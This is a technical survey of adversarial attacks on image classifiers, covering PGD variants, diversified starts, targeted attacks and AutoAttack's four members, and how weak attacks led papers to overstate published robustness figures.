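Changing the loss mattered more than changing the schedule. Replacing standard PGD with APGD lowered the average by 0.84 points with cross-entropy, 0.96 with the margin loss and 1.94 with DLR. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss under standard PGD lowered it by 4.42 points. The averages include a few networks on which cross-entropy fails badly, so the choice of loss matters less on a typical network than these figures suggest.

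Switching losses during a run can also strengthen an attack about as much as a better step schedule. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, PGD that alternated between cross-entropy and the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by 1.05 points more on average than single-loss PGD, and alternating between cross-entropy and DLR lowered it by 1.39 points more. On one adversarially trained ResNet-18, robust accuracy was 27.32% with the best single loss and 25.62% with alternating cross-entropy and DLR. Alternating between the margin loss and DLR gave no improvement on that network, probably because the two losses are so similar.

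With the margin loss and DLR, standard PGD beat APGD by more than one point only on networks where the extreme step size of $2\epsilon$ worked best. A plain PGD step of that length moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of its range, so the attack jumps between corners of the allowed region. Croce and Hein describe this as an informed random search and suspect that these networks' defences distort the loss so much that ordinary gradient ascent fails. On most other networks, steps of $2\epsilon$ did much worse than shorter ones.

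### What the course of an attack reveals

APGD sets its step size according to how the loss has recently changed. In an August 2026 study, Durgule examined whether the course of a PGD attack also shows how robust a network is. He trained three small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. He trained one normally and two adversarially, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1. For each network, he recorded 20-step PGD attacks on 3,000 correctly classified pictures, with one random start per picture and a budget of 0.1. He measured robust accuracy separately, with three restarts.

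| Training | Unaltered pictures (%) | Robust accuracy at 0.1 (%) | Robust accuracy at 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

The average loss followed nearly the same curve on both adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 on one and 0.440 on the other. Durgule recorded these curves at a budget of 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracy differs by only 2.28 points, so one would expect the curves to be similar. He contrasts them with the gap of almost 60 points in robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2, so the comparison does not support his conclusion that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness.

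His result on gradient direction is more convincing. He measured the cosine of the angle between successive gradients, which is 1 when the direction stays the same. At the first step, it averaged 0.758 on the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 on the one trained at 0.2, although the two networks have similar robust accuracy at that budget. A steady gradient direction therefore doesn't indicate whether a network is weak or strong.

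Durgule found that the number of steps before the first error separated the three networks most clearly. Most of that separation must be between the ordinary network, which usually failed after one step, and the other two. The robust accuracies imply that on the two adversarially trained networks, at least about 85% and 89% of the correctly classified pictures survived all 20 steps. He also takes the loss levelling off as evidence that 20 steps were enough, but Croce and Hein's experiments show that PGD's loss can level off well below the loss another search reaches. Durgule notes that he used one small architecture and one dataset, and did not run AutoAttack.

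### Random and diversified starting points

A gradient attack follows the slope of the loss at its starting point, which may not lead to a misclassification. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an input that is a single number and a classifier with three classes. Moving right brings one wrong class's score closer to the correct class's, but not above it within the perturbation budget. The other wrong class's score does exceed the correct one's if the input moves left. The margin loss rises in both directions, so an attack from a random starting point goes the wrong way half the time.

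The usual remedy is to restart PGD from several random points and keep any adversarial example it finds. If one start succeeds with probability $q$, then at least one of $n$ independent starts succeeds with probability $1 - (1-q)^n$. Two starts raise the chance in this example from 50% to 75%. Restarts help much less when few starting points lead to an error. If $q$ is 1%, 20 starts find the error only 18% of the time.

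Random starts may also be less varied than they look. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, drew ten random starting points around each of 100 CIFAR-10 images and compared an adversarially trained network's logits at those points. The average distance between the logits was only 0.38, so the attacks on each image all began from nearly the same network output. This may partly explain why Mądry and colleagues saw such similar final losses from 100,000 random starts.

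Tashiro and colleagues instead pick a random direction in the space of logits. They draw one number between −1 and 1 for each class, which gives a vector $w$, and take two steps that push the logits in that direction:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, (w \cdot z(x^k))\right)\right)$$

PGD then starts from the resulting image, and each restart uses a new $w$. This procedure, called output-diversified initialisation (ODI), raised the average distance between the logits from 0.38 to 6.41, while two steps of ordinary PGD raised it only to 0.43.

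To keep the amount of computation equal, Tashiro and colleagues ran PGD for two fewer steps when they used ODI. With 20 restarts and the margin loss, ODI lowered robust accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, and from 43.5% to 42.3% on an ImageNet network. On their MNIST network, it lowered robust accuracy by only 0.1 points.

The gains varied more across six other CIFAR-10 defences. Going from one PGD run to 20 ordinary restarts lowered robust accuracy by between 0.4 and 3.2 points. Using ODI for the 20 restarts lowered it by a further 0.84 to 16.97 points. The largest drop, from 56.49% to 39.52%, moved that network from third place among the six to last. ODI's benefit comes from using several restarts, since a single random direction can be unhelpful and a single ODI run sometimes does worse than a single ordinary run.

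### Searching in other directions

An attack can also explore more widely by changing the direction of its steps. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, keep APGD's step-size rule but replace the gradient with a direction that depends on earlier steps:

$$s^t = \nabla L(x^t) + \beta^t s^{t-1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha^t\,\mathrm{sign}(s^t)\right)$$

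The weight $\beta^t$ depends on how the gradient changed over the last step. With $g^t = \nabla L(x^t)$ and $d^t = g^{t-1} - g^t$, it is

$$\beta^t = -\frac{g^t \cdot d^t}{s^{t-1} \cdot d^t}$$

On a quadratic function with exact step lengths, this choice keeps each new step from undoing the progress of the previous ones. That guarantee doesn't hold here, because a network's loss is not quadratic and the attack uses only the signs of $s^t$. Yamamura and colleagues call the method Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG) and justify it by its results.

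In tests on 64 robust networks with the margin loss, 100 iterations and five restarts, ACG caused errors on more pictures than APGD on 63 of the networks. The gain was below one percentage point on all but six networks, and reached 6.10 points on one by Ding and colleagues. One ACG run from the centre of the allowed region did at least as well as five APGD runs on about three quarters of the networks. On the Ding network, the single ACG run took about 7 minutes and caused errors on 53.40% of the pictures, while five APGD runs took 22 minutes and caused errors on 49.67%.

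Much of ACG's gain over APGD seems to come from targeting different classes. The margin loss targets the wrong class with the highest score, which can change as the image changes. On CIFAR-10, this class changed during the search for 42.47% of images with ACG, but for only 1.36% with APGD. On average, 0.68% of all images withstood APGD but not ACG, and for 96.14% of these, the two attacks ended up targeting different classes.

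The conjugate directions matter mainly at the start. On the Ding network, Yamamura and colleagues first used them only while the step size was $2\epsilon$, and used gradients after that. The success rate was 55.77%, the same as for ACG throughout. When they instead started with gradients and switched to conjugate directions once the step size had fallen to $\epsilon/2$, the success rate was 49.70%, about the same as for APGD. In a follow-up, *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Yamamura, Oe and colleagues rescale ACG's direction and step size to put successive points further apart, and report that this makes the network's outputs more varied.

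### One run for each wrong class

When an attack fails because it targets the wrong class, trying the classes one at a time can help, as Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack does. For each wrong class $t$, it runs PGD on the loss $z_t - z_y$, the difference between that class's logit and the correct class's, and keeps any adversarial example it finds. In their three-class example, one run moves left and the other moves right, so together they always find the error.

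They prove that this works for any linear classifier if the allowed region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For a linear classifier, each difference $z_t - z_y$ is a linear function of the input, so it has no peaks where an attack could get stuck below the maximum. The margin loss takes the largest of these differences at each point, so it can rise towards several ends of the region, and an attack may settle at one where the loss is below its maximum.

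Gowal and colleagues drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes and looked at the cases in which an error was possible. Two restarts of PGD with the margin loss found an error in 96.16% of these cases, and two targeted runs found one in all of them. When only one of the two wrong classes was within reach, PGD's success rate fell to 92.39%. This makes good classifiers harder to evaluate, since they usually leave few wrong classes within reach.

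Adversarial training tends to make neural networks behave more linearly around each image. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, tuned PGD with 180 restarts of 1,000 steps left 44.51% robust accuracy. MultiTargeted, with 20 restarts for each of the nine wrong classes and the same total number of steps, left 44.05%. On a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, PGD left 53.70% and MultiTargeted left 53.07%. In further tests on four CIFAR-10 networks, adding restarts to PGD soon stopped helping.

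MultiTargeted did slightly worse than PGD on the MNIST network, leaving it with 88.43% accuracy against 88.21% under PGD. Gowal and colleagues found that this network behaves less linearly, so the loss for a single target class can have many peaks. More restarts with one loss can then help more than varying the target class.

Trying every class takes a lot of computation on ImageNet, where a picture has 999 wrong classes. The attacker can limit the runs to the classes with the highest logits on the original picture. On three ImageNet networks, targeting only the top two was a stronger attack than PGD with the same amount of computation. One of these networks had extra "denoising" layers and appeared more robust under ordinary PGD than a similar network without them, but MultiTargeted showed no difference between the two.

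Diversified starts can achieve a similar result with fewer steps. With tuned settings, PGD with ODI reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.00% using 3,000 steps per image, whereas MultiTargeted used 180,000 steps to reach 44.05%. Tashiro and colleagues note that the two methods are closely related. MultiTargeted also pushes the logits in chosen directions, but each direction raises the logit of one wrong class and lowers that of the correct class.

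Croce and Hein tested targeting with APGD and the DLR loss. They compared five untargeted restarts with nine targeted runs, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. Outside MNIST, the targeted version gave the lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases, with a median gain of about 2.5 points. (Six of the 36 used a limit on the overall length of the change instead of a per-pixel limit.)

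| Network | Five untargeted restarts (%) | Nine targeted runs (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 60.64 | 59.54 | −1.10 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 46.03 | 44.28 | −1.75 |
| Zhang and Wang (FeaScatter) | 48.96 | 37.29 | −11.67 |
| Kim and Wang (Sense) | 48.41 | 35.93 | −12.48 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 31.27 | 32.34 | +1.07 |

Only FeaScatter, Sense and Adv-Interp showed gains above 11 points. Ma and colleagues had found strongly imbalanced gradients on all three. The Xiao network, whose output jumps when pixels change slightly, was the one exception to the pattern. On MNIST, the targeted version was weaker on six of nine networks.

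The comparison favours targeting somewhat, since nine runs of 100 iterations use 80% more computation than five. The extra computation is unlikely to explain a drop of 11 points, but it may account for part of the smaller gains. In Gowal and colleagues' comparison with equal computation, targeting gained 0.46 points on the Mądry network, compared with 1.75 here, although the two experiments also used different losses and search procedures.

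A multi-targeted attack is a small ensemble attack, since it runs nine searches with nine different losses and succeeds if any of them does. An evaluator who counts it as a single attack will measure a smaller gap between single and ensemble attacks than one who compares the ensemble with a single run.

The nine searches are still similar, since they all follow gradients of the same network with the same step rule. Adding more attacks of this kind lowers the measured robust accuracy very little. When Gowal and colleagues pooled the successes of MultiTargeted, ordinary PGD and a mixture of the two, robust accuracy was only 0.02 points lower than under MultiTargeted alone on each of the two CIFAR-10 networks.

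## How AutoAttack combines four attacks

AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD, a gradient ascent attack, with FAB and Square to get more variety than gradient ascent alone offers. FAB looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the model misclassify it, and Square searches at random without using gradients.

### How much a union can gain

Let $C$ be the set of test pictures that the network classifies correctly, out of $N$ pictures in all, and let $B_a$ be the success set of attack $a$, meaning the pictures in $C$ that it breaks. The attack alone gives a robust accuracy of

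$$R_a = \frac{|C \setminus B_a|}{N}$$

The ensemble's success set is the union of its members' sets, so its robust accuracy is

$$R_{\text{ens}} = \frac{\left|C \setminus \bigcup_a B_a\right|}{N}$$

Call the strongest member $b$. The union contains everything in $B_b$, so the ensemble's figure is at most $R_b$, and the difference is

$$R_b - R_{\text{ens}} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_a B_a \setminus B_b\right|}{N}$$

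which is the share of pictures that $b$ misses and some other member breaks.

Suppose a network classifies ten test pictures correctly, and attacks A and B each break four of them. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. Their combined robust accuracy depends on which pictures each one breaks.

| Pictures A breaks | Pictures B breaks | Robust accuracy under both |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
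| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 40% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 20% |

A weak attack can also be worth adding. An attack that breaks only pictures 9 and 10 gives a robust accuracy of 80% by itself, but 40% together with A. B in the first row is stronger than this attack, but adds nothing to A.

### The members and their budgets

Croce and Hein fix every setting of the four attacks in advance, so the evaluator has nothing to tune. A forward pass computes the network's output for one picture, and a backward pass computes a gradient. The last column gives the approximate number of passes for a picture on which all four attacks fail.

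| Member | Runs per picture | Length of each run | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy (APGD-CE) | 1 | 100 steps | 200 |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 9, one per target class | 100 steps | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | 9, one per target class | 100 steps | 2,700 |
| Square | 1 | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

On CIFAR-10 the nine targets cover every wrong class, but on ImageNet they leave out 990.

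Croce and Hein chose the attacks for their combined performance. Targeting weakens both APGD and FAB on most of their MNIST networks, but Square is stronger than either on that dataset, so they kept the targeted versions. They left the cross-entropy attack untargeted because cross-entropy is widely used and works best against networks with a random component.

### FAB and the decision boundary

PGD takes the perturbation budget as given and accepts any error within it. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces FAB, which instead looks for the smallest change that makes the network err. The evaluator then checks whether that change fits the budget.

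The decision boundary between two classes consists of the images on which their logits are equal. In a deep network this boundary is curved, but close to the current image $x^k$ a linear approximation of the logits gives a flat one. If $y$ is the correct class and $t$ a wrong one, then under a per-pixel limit the distance from $x^k$ to the flat boundary is

$$d = \frac{|z_t(x^k) - z_y(x^k)|}{\sum_j \left|\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_j} - \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial x_j}\right|}$$

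The numerator is the gap between the two logits. The denominator is the rate at which the gap closes when every pixel value moves in the direction that helps the attacker.

In the cat-and-dog example, "cat" leads by 1.00 on the original picture. The gap closes by 0.10 for each level of brightening in the first pixel and by 0.06 for each level of darkening in the second. Changing both pixels together closes it by 0.16 per level, so the distance is 1.00 / 0.16 = 6.25 grey levels. At (106.25, 143.75), both logits are 0.625. Once FAB has found this distance, it can be compared with any budget. An attacker can cause an error with a budget of 7 levels but not with 6. PGD would need a separate run for each budget.

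The toy classifier is linear, so one step is enough. On a real network the approximation holds only nearby, and FAB has to repeat the step. Each time it finds the shift $\delta^k$ that takes the current image to the flat boundary and the shift $\delta$ that takes the original image $x$ to the same boundary. The next image is a weighted average of the two results, pushed slightly too far so that it crosses the true boundary sooner:

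$$x^{k+1} = \text{clip}\left((1-\lambda)(x^k + 1.05\,\delta^k) + \lambda\,(x + 1.05\,\delta)\right)$$

Clipping keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The weight $\lambda$, which was at most 0.1 in the CIFAR-10 experiments, biases the search towards the original image. DeepFool, an earlier attack that also approximates the decision boundary as flat, lacks this bias and stops at the first misclassified image it finds.

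When an image causes an error, FAB records the size of the change, moves the image a tenth of the way back to the original and continues from there. This lets it follow the boundary towards smaller changes. The image may exceed the budget during the search, as long as the smallest change found is within it.

Multiplying all logits by a constant scales the numerator and denominator of $d$ equally, so it doesn't affect FAB. Croce and Hein show the advantage of this on a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues that was trained without adversarial training. At a budget of 8/255, PGD with cross-entropy left the network with 90.2% robust accuracy at both step sizes tested. After Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, the same attack left 12.9% with the smaller step and 2.5% with the larger. FAB left 0.3% without rescaling.

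FAB does not always beat PGD, though. Croce and Hein compared the two, with 100 restarts each, on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five per-pixel budgets. Of all the attacks they tested, FAB gave the lowest robust accuracy in 17 of the 30 cases and PGD in 12. In FAB's worst case, its robust accuracy was 17.1 points higher than the best attack's. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD did best in 13 of 15 cases.

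The original FAB needs the gradient of every logit at each step, which takes too much time and memory with 1,000 classes. The targeted version in AutoAttack uses only the boundary with one wrong class per run. It still counts any error as a success, even if the network predicts a different wrong class.

### Square and random search

Square needs only the network's scores. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) built it on random search, a 1960s optimisation method that proposes a random change and keeps it only if the objective improves. Their objective is the logit margin.

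The attack starts by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within each stripe, it raises or lowers each colour channel by the full budget, at random. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a square window at a random position.
2. For each colour channel, choose at random between raising and lowering, and set the whole window to the original values plus or minus $\epsilon$.
3. Run the network on the new picture.
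4. Keep the change if the margin has moved towards an error.

The search ends when it finds an adversarial example or runs out of queries. Throughout the search, nearly every pixel value is at one end of its allowed range, where Andriushchenko and colleagues observe that successful perturbations usually lie. They chose square windows because convolutional networks process images through small square filters, and they found these networks particularly sensitive to stripes and to patches of uniform change.

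The windows shrink on a fixed schedule, much as the steps of a gradient attack do. In AutoAttack the first window covers about 80% of the picture, which on CIFAR-10 means 29 × 29 pixels. The area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries, so the last thousand queries test windows of 4 × 4 pixels. (The schedule was designed for 10,000 queries, and AutoAttack uses the first half of it.)

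Square only compares the margin before and after a change, so it can make progress where the gradient is zero, misleading or undefined. However, each query gives it very little information. On most CIFAR-10 networks it is by far the weakest of the four attacks.

### Only the surviving pictures go on

AutoAttack counts a picture as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds, so attacking that picture again wouldn't change the result. It therefore runs the attacks in a fixed order (APGD-CE, APGD with targeted DLR, FAB, then Square) and gives each one only the pictures that no earlier attack has broken.

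How much computation this saves depends on the network. The Pang network without adversarial training classifies 9,352 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. It still classifies 8,948 correctly after APGD-CE but none after APGD with targeted DLR, so FAB and Square do not run. A robust network requires more computation, because each picture that no attack breaks needs the full 9,700 passes or so. In July 2025, Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less is More?*, counted the passes on an adversarially trained WideResNet that withstood AutoAttack on about two thirds of 1,000 test pictures. The average per picture was 196 passes for APGD-CE alone, 1,440 for both APGD attacks and 6,683 for all four attacks.

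The order of the attacks does not change the final robust accuracy, apart from the effect of random starting points. It does change the amount of computation, because running Square first would use up to 5,000 passes on each image that APGD-CE can break with 200.

The order of the attacks also affects how useful each one looks. If the evaluator runs FAB third, its count of successes leaves out the images that APGD has already broken. To measure an attack's own strength, the evaluator has to run it on every correctly classified image, as Croce and Hein did in their 2020 evaluation of published defences.

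### Insurance against a member that fails

The individual results make it possible to separate two benefits of the ensemble. Suppose an evaluator would otherwise have run only attack $a$. The ensemble then lowers the measured robust accuracy by

$$R_a - R_{\text{ens}} = (R_a - R_b) + (R_b - R_{\text{ens}})$$

The first bracket is what the evaluator loses by picking a member other than $b$, the strongest against this network. The ensemble protects against this loss, but an evaluator who guessed $b$ correctly would not need that protection. The second bracket is the gain from combining members that break different images, which no single member can provide.

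The table gives Croce and Hein's robust accuracies, in percent, for eight of their networks. The last column is the second bracket, in points.

| Network | APGD-CE | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Gain over best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 0.01 |
| Mądry | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 0.24 |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli | 41.72 | 38.50 | 38.97 | 47.69 | 38.50 | 0.00 |
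| Wang and Zhang | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 2.17 |
| Xiao | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 1.94 |
| Chan | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Pang, no adversarial training | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 0.06 |

Running all four attacks can make a large difference when one of them fails. In the main comparison, APGD-CE's largest shortfall against the best member was 89 percentage points, on the Pang network. The largest was almost 71 points for Square, on the Chan network, and 59 points for FAB, on the Xiao network. For APGD with targeted DLR it was just under 12 points, also on the Xiao network. Square did even worse in an additional test on another defence by Pang and colleagues, where it left the network with 88.55% accuracy and APGD with targeted DLR left it with 0.01%.

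These failures have different causes, so they occur on different networks. APGD-CE failed on the Pang network because of the scale of the logits, which doesn't affect FAB or DLR. FAB relies on a linear approximation of the logits and didn't find a single adversarial example on the discontinuous Xiao network, so its result of 79.28% is the network's accuracy on unaltered images.

Square was the strongest member on the Xiao network and on all nine MNIST networks, though it tied with APGD at 0% on one. On the MNIST network by Jang and colleagues, it left accuracy more than five points lower than any gradient attack did. Using only APGD with targeted DLR, the safest single choice, would therefore have noticeably overstated robustness on MNIST as a whole.

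APGD-CE was never the strongest member on these networks, but it was the strongest in all nine evaluations of networks with a random component. Such a network can give different answers for the same image. An adversarial example that barely crosses the decision boundary may therefore fail on the next try, which makes FAB unsuitable because it returns images on or very near the boundary. Maximising cross-entropy pushes the probability of the correct class as low as possible, so the resulting example can tolerate more random variation. For the randomised networks, Croce and Hein used untargeted losses and averaged 20 gradients at each step.

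Croce and Hein observe that at least one of the four attacks always worked well. Their evidence is mostly a comparison of the attacks with one another, so a defence that resisted all four would have looked robust. The Xiao network is a partial example. AutoAttack left it with 18.50% robust accuracy, but when they ran Square alone with ten restarts of 10,000 queries, robust accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

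### The gain from breaking different pictures

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 pictures, so the gain of 0.01 points on the Carmon network is a single picture. APGD with targeted DLR left 5,954 pictures correctly classified, and the other three attacks together broke one of those. On the Moosavi-Dezfooli network, they broke no additional pictures. FAB was only 0.47 points weaker than APGD there, but APGD also broke every picture that FAB broke, as in the first row of the ten-picture example.

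The Wang and Zhang network, which classifies 92.82% of unaltered pictures correctly, is closer to the second row. Its robust accuracy is almost the same under FAB (29.10%) as under APGD with targeted DLR (29.73%). But another attack in the ensemble succeeded on 217 of the pictures FAB failed on, and on at least 280 of those APGD failed on. On the Xiao network, Square's random search was the strongest attack, but the gradient attacks succeeded on 194 pictures it failed on, even though the best of them was 12 points weaker overall.

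Gains of this size are unusual. On half of the 28 CIFAR-10 networks in the main comparison with a per-pixel budget, the ensemble gained no more than 0.03 points over its best member, and it gained more than half a point on only seven. Five of the seven come from the methods in which Ma and colleagues found strongly imbalanced gradients (FeaScatter, Adv-Interp, Sense and two versions of Bilateral). The other two are the Atzmon network, whose cross-entropy gradients vanish, and the Xiao network. Combining different attacks seems to help mainly where something is wrong with the gradients. On the six networks trained against a limit on the overall length of the change, the ensemble gained nothing.

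AutoAttack improved more on APGD-CE alone when the networks had a random component. On an adversarially trained one by Yang and colleagues, accuracy was 30.1% under APGD-CE and 26.3% under AutoAttack. In the other eight evaluations, accuracy was 0.4 to 3.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under APGD-CE.

For an ordinary adversarially trained network, most of AutoAttack's benefit came from having one strong attack. This is clearest in the 15 CIFAR-10 networks that were most robust at a budget of 8/255, most of which use some variant of adversarial training. Running only APGD-CE would have overstated their robust accuracy by 3.66 points on average. Switching to APGD with targeted DLR, the strongest attack on all 15, removes 3.58 of these points, and the other attacks remove the remaining 0.08. Two networks on which APGD-CE did especially badly raise the average considerably, but the median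 improvement from the switch is still 2.65 points. Part of the improvement comes from more searching, since the targeted attack takes nine times as many steps as APGD-CE.

### Leaving members out

Melis and colleagues tested whether the same holds for newer networks by adding AutoAttack's four attacks one at a time. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, three robust networks (two convolutional and one transformer) and a fourth network with Xiao and colleagues' defence. The figures are the percentages of pictures broken by at least one of the attacks added so far, with each pixel changed by at most 8/255 and no random starts.

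| Network | APGD-CE | Plus APGD, targeted DLR | Plus FAB | Plus Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 28.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 38.8 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| XCiT-L12 (transformer) | 40.3 | 41.8 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| ResNet-18 with Xiao's defence | 64.3 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 86.5 |

FAB broke one extra picture on the three robust networks and Square broke none, although these two attacks account for most of the passes. Square broke another 109 pictures on the fourth network. Melis and colleagues conclude that evaluators should run only the two APGD attacks on standard robust networks and keep the full set for when they suspect that a defence obscures its gradients.

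The zeros for FAB are partly due to its place in the order. On the Carmon network, FAB alone reduced robust accuracy to 60.12%, compared with 61.74% for APGD-CE, so it would have looked useful if it had run second. The experiment does show that FAB adds almost nothing after APGD with targeted DLR has run.

It is hard to tell which networks need the full ensemble. FeaScatter, Adv-Interp, Sense and Bilateral are the adversarially trained networks on which the extra attacks mattered, yet they passed the usual checks for gradient masking. On Bilateral, one of the two Wang and Zhang networks, robust accuracy was 33.61% under APGD with targeted DLR, 31.19% under FAB and 29.35% under the full ensemble. An evaluator who skipped FAB and Square on that network to save computation could have reported a figure up to about four points too high and seen no sign of the error.

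Some researchers run reduced versions of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB because it was ineffective against the networks under study, reduces the attacks from 100 steps to 40, and uses a quarter of the test images. Its robust accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than those from the standard evaluation. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) keeps all four attacks for images, but by default it gives the gradient attacks only 10 steps, with five restarts, and Square 2,000 queries. A robust accuracy reported "under AutoAttack" can therefore come from a much shorter search than Croce and Hein specified, and is comparable with theirs only if the budgets match.

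## How much weak attacks overstated published robustness

Before AutoAttack existed, researchers had already found defences that only looked robust. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, as Talluri (2026) recounts in *AUTO-ART*. Many of these defences masked their gradients, for instance by passing the image through a step with no usable gradient. To attack such a network, they ran it unchanged but computed the gradient as if that step were smooth. The same year, Uesato and colleagues used attacks that need no gradient and gave a similar warning about defences that only looked robust.

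Carlini and colleagues turned these lessons into evaluation guidelines in 2019, and papers on new defences began to include sanity checks. *Adversarial Concurrent Training* (2020), a typical example, proposes a variant of adversarial training and reports that white-box attacks on its network were stronger than black-box ones, as they should be. Accuracy under 100-step PGD fell steadily as the budget grew, from 81.47% at one grey level to 42.98% at 10 and 0% at 100. Such checks can detect useless gradients, but they don't measure how much an ordinary attack overstates robustness. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could evaluate their defences incorrectly.

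### Reported and re-measured accuracy

Croce and Hein compared AutoAttack's results on 49 deterministic networks with the robust accuracies reported in the original papers. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for 8. It gave an accuracy 0.03 points higher for the other network, which the original authors had tested using a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, far more computation than AutoAttack uses.

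The table shows ten of the CIFAR-10 networks, with accuracies in percent and differences in points.

| Network | Reported | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alayrac | 56.30 | 56.03 | −0.27 |
| Carmon | 62.5 | 59.53 | −2.97 |
| Mądry (standard adversarial training) | 47.04 | 44.04 | −3.00 |
| TRADES | 56.43 | 53.08 | −3.35 |
| Rice | 58 | 53.42 | −4.58 |
| Pang, adversarially trained | 55.0 | 43.48 | −11.52 |
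| Kim and Wang (Sense) | 57.23 | 34.22 | −23.01 |
| Zhang and Wang (FeaScatter) | 60.6 | 36.64 | −23.96 |
| Zhang and Xu (Adv-Interp) | 68.7 | 36.45 | −32.25 |
| Wang and Zhang (Bilateral) | 66.9 | 26.93 | −39.97 |

The 28 CIFAR-10 networks with a per-pixel budget fall into two groups. The original papers overstated the robustness of 17 networks by 0.27 to 5.74 points, and the one network whose robustness they did not overstate also belongs in this group. They overstated the robustness of the other ten by 11.52 to 39.97 points. The mean overstatement is 11.7 points and the median 4.0, so the mean describes neither group well. Talluri writes that Croce and Hein documented an overestimate of more than 10 points "in most cases", but this was true of only 13 of the 49 networks.

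A better single attack would have corrected many of the published figures. APGD with targeted DLR gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 45 of the 49 networks, whereas APGD with cross-entropy did so for only 21. Most of the original evaluations were therefore about as good as a well-run cross-entropy attack, but they needed a different loss, or a separate search for each wrong class, to find the lower accuracy.

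Some of the smaller differences may have other causes, because Croce and Hein retrained a network when they could not get the original, and some papers had tested only part of the test set. The 49 networks are also not a complete survey, because several authors did not reply or could not supply a model.

Networks with a random component fared worse. Their accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than reported in all nine evaluations, by more than 10 points in seven and more than 25 in three. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network by Yang and colleagues fell from 52.8% to 26.3%, and that of one by Grathwohl and colleagues fell from 47.6% to 9.9%.

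Weak attacks also put the networks in the wrong order, because they overstate the robustness of some networks more than others. The order of two networks reverses when the higher figure is overstated by more than the other and the difference is larger than its reported lead. Wang and Zhang reported robustness 19.9 points higher than Mądry and colleagues did, but their figure was overstated by 37 points more, so their network is 17 points behind under AutoAttack.

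Of the other 27 CIFAR-10 networks, 18 had a higher reported accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' network. Under AutoAttack, eight of those 18 were less robust than that network, including five of the top eight by reported accuracy. A reader who chose a training method for its high published accuracy would have had a good chance of choosing one worse than the 2017 baseline.

The ranking can also change among networks without such failures, because each paper chose its own attack. Rice and colleagues reported robust accuracy 1.7 points higher than Alayrac and colleagues did, but under AutoAttack their network scores 2.6 points lower than Alayrac and colleagues' network.

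### What misled the original attacks

Wang and Zhang trained their network on softened labels, as did Zhang and Xu. Ma and colleagues suspected that such labels cause imbalanced gradients. With such gradients, an ordinary attack mostly lowers the correct class's logit and never raises another class's logit enough to change the prediction.

Softened labels alone may not cause the problem. According to *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), even heavy label smoothing does not mask gradients when the training attack takes several steps, and smoothing lowered the robust accuracy of TRADES from 52.8% to 51.9%. Ma and colleagues' results don't fully fit this, because adding smoothing to standard adversarial training raised robust accuracy under PGD but not under their own attack. The two papers may differ because they used different amounts of smoothing or different training methods, but smoothing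 did not make the network more robust in either.

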